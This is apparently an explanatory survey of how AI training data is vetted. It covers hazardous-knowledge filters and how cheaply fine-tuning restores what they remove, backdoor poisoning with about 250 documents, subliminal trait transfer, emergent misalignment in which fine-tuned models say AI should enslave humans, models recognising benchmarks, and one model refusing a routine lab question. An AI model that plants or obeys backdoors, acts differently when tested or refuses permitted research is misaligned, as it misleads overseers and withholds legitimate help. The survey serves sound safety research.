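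Leaked keys are easier to deal with than leaked faces or dates of birth, because the owner can cancel a key and make every copy useless at once. Ayrey's team found a Brazilian lender's key that someone had pasted into a chatbot. A public collection of chatbot conversations had captured it, and about 18 copies had spread, but the lender needed to cancel the key only once.

### The legal bar on looking

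US law prevents most people from checking which abuse images a filter missed, so few can estimate its recall. Thiel said that researchers are not allowed to search for the material and would have to report any they came across, which helps explain why complaints about LAION-5B stayed anecdotal for so long. LAION never opened its 2,236 links, so it cannot tell how many still led to abuse images.

The restriction also slows the people who build detectors. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group the US government has authorised to handle the material. When a classifier performs badly, Thorn's engineers must wait for an authorised partner to review the images and report back. One reason for the caution is that offenders could pose as safety researchers to exploit a broad exemption.

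The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that July and referred to committee, would create a voluntary federal framework for finding, removing and reporting child sexual abuse images in scraped training data. Developers and data collectors who followed it would be protected from lawsuits over that work, except in cases such as recklessness or gross negligence. The bill gives no such protection to independent auditors, although an outside researcher found the images in LAION-5B.

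## Hazardous knowledge and what removing it does to a model

A developer can lawfully train a model on virology papers, explosives safety manuals and reports of software flaws. Most people who read such documents mean no harm, but a model trained on enough of them might help somebody who does. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. For example, some of the knowledge a scientist needs to make a vaccine is also knowledge a terrorist would need to make a biological weapon. Including these documents in a corpus wrongs nobody, unlike including copied diaries or abuse images, so the case for removing them depends on how removal affects the finished model.

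Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by running classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers. Both methods leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can train it to stop refusing and run it without the classifiers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering among the measures that instead limit what a model can do.

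### A keyword list and then a classifier

The most detailed public test of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. In its own account of the paper, EleutherAI reasons that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

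Their filter has two stages. The researchers first had a language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program searches every document for these keywords and keeps any that contain fewer than two of them. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of those for a shorter final training stage, similar to Olmo 3's midtraining. A small classifier then scores the remaining documents, because a word like "pathogen" can appear in a kitchen hygiene leaflet as well as in a paper on making a virus more infectious. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold and keeps the others.

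Searching for words takes very little computation, so doing it first saves a lot. The classifier processed less than a tenth of the documents and used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers compared two filters, and used the classifier in only one of them, for the final stage.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Final-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
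| Keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% |

In the final stage, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. The team removed all the flagged pretraining documents from both models' data, presumably including many harmless ones. It chose to over-filter because it cared more about recall than precision.

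O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models given the best rival safeguard, "circuit breaking", which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge or common sense.

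The team also tried adding false information by having another model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

### Choosing a classifier

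Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest looked for names from a list. Another used two language models, one of them trained on hazardous text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than the other did. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

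F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 100 hazardous documents among 10,000, the strict threshold would have an F1 of 0.67 and the loose one 0.49. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a developer willing to lose 180 harmless documents to catch 30 more hazardous ones should not choose a threshold by F1 alone.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. For the harmless examples, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's larger models, to answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, they used a version of the model without refusal training to answer WMDP questions. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written rules, which had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the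 whole corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

The small model alone worked better. With Sonnet added, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question is short and stays on topic, whereas a web page may mention a nerve agent halfway through a discussion of Cold War history. They also suspect that written rules are worse than labelled examples at separating harmful text from harmless text. The test may also have favoured Sonnet because versions of the same model had written all the test documents.

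A vetter should therefore test a classifier on a labelled sample of the actual corpus. The Anthropic team read some of the documents its filter had flagged and found the kind of material it wanted to remove, but this checks only the filter's precision.

### What a 33% reduction means

Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Anthropic's headline figure is a 33% reduction, which matches the drop in accuracy above chance. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, which is a third less.

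The headline makes the change sound larger than it was, although subtracting the chance level is reasonable because no filter can remove lucky guesses. If each model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, then based on these scores the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. Each score also has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the true reduction could be from about 25% to 40%.

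The filtered model showed no significant decline in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Stricter thresholds mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The limited side effects are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a highly capable model, because the unfiltered model had learned very little of the hazardous material.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

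A model can learn from a few words in an otherwise unrelated document. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English pages, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A document filter has to delete the whole page or keep the phrase. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead used a classifier to score each token in context. They tested two ways of handling flagged tokens. "Masking" leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. "Removal" also replaces them with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

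The researchers used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, much as a developer might try to remove weapons knowledge while keeping the related science. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did.

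The researchers express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then calculate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well. For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

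Prediction error falls slowly as computation increases, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not make the filtered model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If error were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, that slowdown would mean an error about 1.6 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown an error about 1.2 times as high.

Medical exams give a more direct measure, and the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of exam questions. The token-filtered models were correct far less often when they wrote their own answers to common health questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

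Both kinds of filtering had more effect as the models grew, even though one might expect larger models to fill the gaps by inference. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

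Small labelling errors greatly weaken the filter. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, the slowdown fell sharply. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, but the model then gets worse at everything.

### How long the effect lasts

Filtering an open-weight model's training data is useful only if the removed knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on encyclopedia articles restored none of the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own data, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

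A study led from the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026 gives a less favourable picture. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

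The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the data. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, had nearly two-thirds of that filter's effect on predicting viral sequences.

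Further training on the withheld proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, the computation would cost between 47 and 79 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, so a safeguard can be cheap to undo even when it is ten times as durable as the alternatives.

These prices cover computation but not data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding suitable text may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The argument is much weaker for viral proteins, because most of their sequences are in public databases. Filtering should protect best where hazardous material is scarce or only an expert would recognise it.

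The protein results offer some support for controlling access to data. When the researchers left out one group of viruses, the models got worse mainly on that group and did not readily make up the loss by learning from the others. If a laboratory kept its most dangerous sequences private, outsiders might therefore struggle to restore a model's ability on those viruses. But the tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the risk of someone making a pathogen.

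Some developers have relied on filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI's summary of the study. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes similar weaknesses in filtered biological models, some of which easily relearned the missing knowledge and some of which had never fully lost it. The finding may also apply beyond specialist models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than every open protein model in the comparison.

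It is unclear whether the effects of filtering last longer in larger models. In the protein models, the removed knowledge was harder to restore as size increased. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models to lack medical knowledge, and the difficulty of restoring it stayed roughly level or fell slightly with size. They then combined filtering with pretraining steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions on some of the removed documents. In a model with a billion parameters, this made the knowledge more than 20 times as hard to restore, with little harm to general ability. Even so, restoring it took very little training compared with pretraining.

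### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can also use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no defence they tested stopped every attack.

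An assistant that can search the web could therefore retrieve much of what its developer removed. The researchers reply that the assistant adds little, since the user could have done the same search. That is true for a fact in an abstract, but a capable model might explain a difficult paper or combine several. The experiment's questions needed only ordinary reading, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model could do either.

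Rathi and Radford think removing hazardous knowledge would help developers who run models on their own servers. A model without that knowledge would have to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which would give a monitoring classifier more text for detecting the danger.

### Losing useful science

Scientists can object that these filters remove documents they need. *Deep Ignorance* reports no noticeable loss in high-school and college biology, but its test excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The result therefore offers little reassurance to virologists, who would lose the most. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found a similar trade-off when removing biology from a model. A strict filter removed more biological knowledge but also discarded text on medicine, chemistry and the environment that a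 weaker filter kept.

Refusals also hinder research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biology researcher describes asking several models how a chemical breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step in identifying the microbes in those samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. This is one question, but it shows why anyone judging how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness should compare the filtered model with one that has other safeguards, not with one that has none.

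A developer could reduce the loss by giving different users different models. Training a separate model for every combination of subjects would be very expensive, so Roland and colleagues built a single model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text on each subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can then switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a trusted laboratory. When a module was switched off, the 800-million-parameter model performed much like one trained on filtered data, and the team needed one training run instead of five.

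*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping all the hazardous knowledge but training the model to refuse unless the developer's server inserts a special marker. This preserves more scientific knowledge, but the hazardous knowledge is still there if somebody gets around the mechanism. The method therefore suits models that stay on a company's servers better than models anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third arrangement, in which the model lacks the knowledge and trusted users get access to a database of it. The model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be useful.

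### Whether filtered models still refuse

The 4chan experiment, in which some toxic training text made later safety measures work better, suggests that a model needs to know about harm to avoid it. On that view, a model that has never read about weapons might fail to recognise a request for one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the finding applies to propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A recipe for a pathogen depends on specific facts from a small set of documents, so removing those documents could work even though removing insults does not.

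To test refusal, Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

They suggest that a token-filtered model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. But while the filtered models could tell medical text from other text, they were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other would struggle with a model that had learned neither. Filtering therefore works best with refusal training when the developer wants to block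 a whole subject.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A program that finds documents about nerve agents can just as easily find documents about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that safety researchers are building tools that governments and companies can use for censorship. They cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and building a list of sensitive keywords, a method much like the first stage of *Deep Ignorance*. China's standard for checking training data also lists political content among its risks.

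One group's censorship can also affect other developers' models, even if those developers don't filter their own data. Western models tend to give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. Filters can also suppress views that nobody meant to target, for instance by removing text from minority groups.

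Censoring a model by filtering its training data is expensive because the censor has to control and pay for pretraining, whereas changing a chatbot's hidden instructions costs almost nothing. But filtering affects the model more deeply and is probably harder to notice. A user who gets a refusal knows that something has been withheld, while a model trained without any text about an event may give a vague or false answer, with no sign that anyone removed the facts.

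Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm, so they call for better auditing and competition between models rather than an end to the research. Their objection is a strong argument for publishing what filters remove. Anyone who could read the keyword list would see whether it contained the names of toxins or of dissidents. But publishing everything a good filter removed would help people trying to make weapons. O'Brien's team published its filtering code but withheld the removed documents, which is a sensible compromise.

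Companies have published much less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) notes that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model reports filtering out hazardous biosecurity text. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly over copyright. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer language model, mentions filters for adult content and personal data and leaves detection of "individual harms" to future work. Neither company's description is detailed enough for an outsider to tell which topics the filters removed or how much harmless text they also removed.

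## Data that looks harmless but changes a model's behaviour

Some training data changes a model's behaviour in ways that the data's subject doesn't predict. Researchers have made models favour owls by training them on lists of numbers, and made others praise Nazis by training them on faulty computer code. A person who read every item in those datasets would find nothing about owls or Nazis. Filters for hazardous knowledge can miss such effects because they judge a document by its subject, on the reasonable assumption that a model trained on virology papers learns virology. Developers therefore can't rely only on reading the data, or running a classifier on it, to predict what a model will learn.

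### Poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately planting training items to change what a model does. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they don't include the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more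 than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

For the largest model, 0.1% of the training data would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one six-hundredth of that. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

Anyone who opened one of these documents would probably notice something odd, but a random sample from a corpus of billions would almost certainly miss all 250. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the rate varied between experiments, so a developer can't count on later training to remove it. The experiments don't show that 250 documents would teach a behaviour subtler than gibberish to the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

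### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A reader may notice nothing odd in some synthetic data that changes a model's behaviour. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the original experiment on this effect, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud's team instructed one model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour, even after the team filtered out numbers with negative associations.

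Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model's paraphrases of ordinary sentences could pass a trait to another model. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and then paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Student models trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

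In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a teacher model's traits reach its student. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was generating numbers, its students picked up almost none of the trait. They could also predict which traits would pass by adding the direction to the original model. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, this didn't change the model's preferences, and no student picked up a preference for those animals. On this account, traits pass poorly between different models because each model represents "cat" differently.

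Researchers disagree about whether the effect would occur in normal development. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also weakened when they removed the standing instruction used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with that instruction and in 13% when it opened with none, compared with 9% for the original model.

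Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
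|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models are much smaller than commercial ones, but the results suggest that subliminal learning is not specific to LoRA. The risk is still greatest when developers train a model on text from an earlier copy of it, which is common.

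Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When they drew numbers at random, matching only the teacher's frequencies, the smaller models still showed 40 to 92% of the effect. An auditor could compare such frequencies with those from a clean model, but could not tell from a surplus of some number which animal the teacher had been told to love.

Rewriting the data isn't a dependable remedy either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a teacher model's written reasoning did not reliably both block the trait and preserve what the student model was supposed to learn. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly, which gives developers another reason to keep provenance records for synthetic data.

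The tester still has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this. The researchers fine-tune copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher model, and record how each dataset changes the parameters. The trait changes them in much the same way each time, while the effects of the tasks vary between datasets. The researchers then calculate the most consistent direction of change, exaggerate it in the model and see which topics start to appear in its output. This recovered animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method takes several trial fine-tunings, and the calculation always produces some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait.

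### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training data with a visible fault whose effect was hard to predict from it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of test tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

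This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. A security scanner would flag the code in both insecure datasets, so it could not distinguish the one that would damage the model's general behaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers. If so, a vetter has to read requests and answers together.

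The effect is less common than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight test questions were picked because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Leading developers have little reason to be reassured by this, because their models are the largest.

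Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that simply stopping early would probably not work. The later evidence covers more models and is more encouraging, but developers can use it only by testing the model repeatedly for misalignment during training, not by vetting the data.

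*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment also shifts substantially when different judges score the same outputs, and that the cause of emergent misalignment remains contested. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad "persona" that the model acquired earlier. In an experiment reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of internal directions associated with such a persona throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both results suggest that a dataset's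 effect depends partly on the model it trains, so inspecting the data alone could not fully predict it.

### Stories and essays about AI

A model could acquire such a persona from its pretraining corpus, which contains much fiction and commentary about machines that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining*, the 2026 study that compared adding good examples with removing bad ones, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning narrowed these differences but did not eliminate them.

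The models chose between actions in written scenarios, which is weaker evidence than their behaviour in real use. Still, the result complicates vetting, because an essay on why an AI system might deceive its makers is lawful and may be accurate, and a filter for toxic or hazardous text is unlikely to flag it. Deleting all such essays would also remove much of what a model could learn about AI safety. Adding good examples worked better than deleting bad ones, so a developer would do better to measure the balance of good and bad examples in the corpus than to search for individual documents to remove.

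### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, inflates a model's test scores, though it may have no noticeable effect on how the model treats its users. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in some subject but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68%, because it gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest. If the test is meant to establish whether the model is safe to release, the inflated score could lead to a bad decision.

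The usual check splits each test question into runs of consecutive words, perhaps 13 at a time, and searches the corpus for the same runs. Fan and colleagues used this technique with longer runs to find copies of newspaper articles. Runs that are too short match common phrases, while runs that are too long can miss a copy in which one word has changed.

Paraphrased test questions escape filters that look for matching wording. A test might include the question "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells all but 9. How many are left?" A training document might contain "After a sale, nine of a shepherd's seventeen animals remain. How big is the flock now?" The two share no run of three words, but the second gives away the answer to the first. Translations escape in the same way, and synthetic data makes the problem worse because models often produce it by rewriting existing text. A developer can use another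 model to compare meanings, but this also flags questions that merely resemble each other, and comparing every test question with billions of documents is expensive.

Training data can also teach a model about a test without containing its questions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from the company Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found examples in a preference dataset that taught models details of well-known benchmarks. A model trained on the dataset was better at naming the benchmark a question came from. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, and an overlap check would not reveal this. The safest test uses questions that were written after the developer finished collecting data and then kept private.

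### Predicting and tracing effects

Several methods use a model to examine the data, because a dataset's effect depends on the model. Some can reveal a problem before training, while others only help find the cause afterwards.

Influence functions belong to the second group. They estimate how a trained model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

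Here ∇L describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on the training example, and ∇f describes the effect of the same changes on the output. H measures how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters change, which determines how far the extra weight would move them. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer, a positive result means the example made that answer more likely.

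For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, object that the method is still approximate and takes a lot of computation, and that its results become unstable as the data and goals change between training stages. The method also scores examples one by one, and the approximation could easily miss the influence of a single insecure program among 6,000.

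Developers can use Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025 by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, to spot data that may change a model's behaviour before training on it. To find a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as flattery, the researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtract the average activity in the second case from that in the first. To score a dataset, they measure how far its answers lie along this direction, subtract the same measure for the model's own answers to the same requests, and average the differences. Training on a dataset with a high score should push the model towards flattery.

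In tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, these scores predicted how fine-tuning would change the traits. They also flagged problem examples in real conversations that a filter based on a language model had missed. However, someone has to name the trait first. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a related method that depends less on naming traits in advance. It averages the model's internal representations of a dataset and adds the average to a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on that data. The copy may then show the biases that training would produce, but testers still have to ask questions that would reveal them.

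It is less clear how well such scores work on subliminal data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the parameter changes that training on such data would produce correlate with the direction of the teacher's trait. An audit could use this correlation, but the auditor would again need to have the direction beforehand.

Goodfire's predictive data debugging looks for traits in the data without specifying them in advance. It works on the pairs of answers used in preference tuning, one chosen and one rejected. Bhalla and colleagues run both answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They group related features and look for groups that are more active in the chosen answers. Training should make the concepts those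 groups represent more common in the model's output.

They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used in training Olmo 3. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model changed (an R² of 0.9) for broad features, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of request, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test requests also came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for requests unlike those in the training data.

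The method found problems that the developers of Olmo 3 presumably hadn't thought to test for. Some chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and preference tuning did make models more likely to comply with such requests. Other chosen answers flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a cluster of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

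Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. Adjusting the reward during training restored the lost safeguards fairly consistently in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also tried to reduce four narrower behaviours, including the flattery and the fish stories, but achieved a statistically reliable reduction only in invented web links. They had filtered the fish stories out of the preference data, but the model still became more likely to write them, probably because the fine-tuning data from the previous stage contained a larger cluster of similar stories. Cleaning the data for one stage can therefore fail if another stage's data teaches the same behaviour. Goodfire, which sells a product based on the method, has not yet extended the method to other training stages.

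The work was possible because Olmo 3's entire training process is public. Ai2 (2026), which built the model, explains that Goodfire could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official versions of the model. Only the developer could do the same with a closed model.

A developer can also prepare during training to trace a model's answers to their source datasets. Mo and colleagues gave each dataset a tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag to their answers whenever a special marker appeared in the prompt. With five datasets, the tags were correct about 96% of the time. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier was correct about 98% of the time but, unlike the tagging models, failed when the answers were single letters. The method cannot be added to a finished model, and nobody has tried it with millions of sources.

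A correct tag also doesn't prove that a dataset caused an answer. In the main test, the questions came from the same five collections as the training data, so a model could produce the correct tag from the type of question alone. Emergent misalignment would be a much harder case. When a model trained on insecure code outputs that AI should enslave humans, neither the question nor the answer resembles the code, and the experiments didn't test whether the tag would still identify the code as the source.

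## How much checking is enough

A developer's report on checking a corpus is more useful if it includes an upper limit on the share of faulty documents, the checkers' confidence in that limit, and an estimate of their method's recall, which is the share of faulty documents it detects. If developers say only that they checked the corpus "thoroughly", readers can't tell how many faults could remain.

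### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads n documents chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the corpus is faulty, each document has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants the largest p that still fits the result reasonably well. By convention, this is the p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of turning up:

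(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a simpler approximation. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and people who monitor drug safety also apply it to subgroups of patients.

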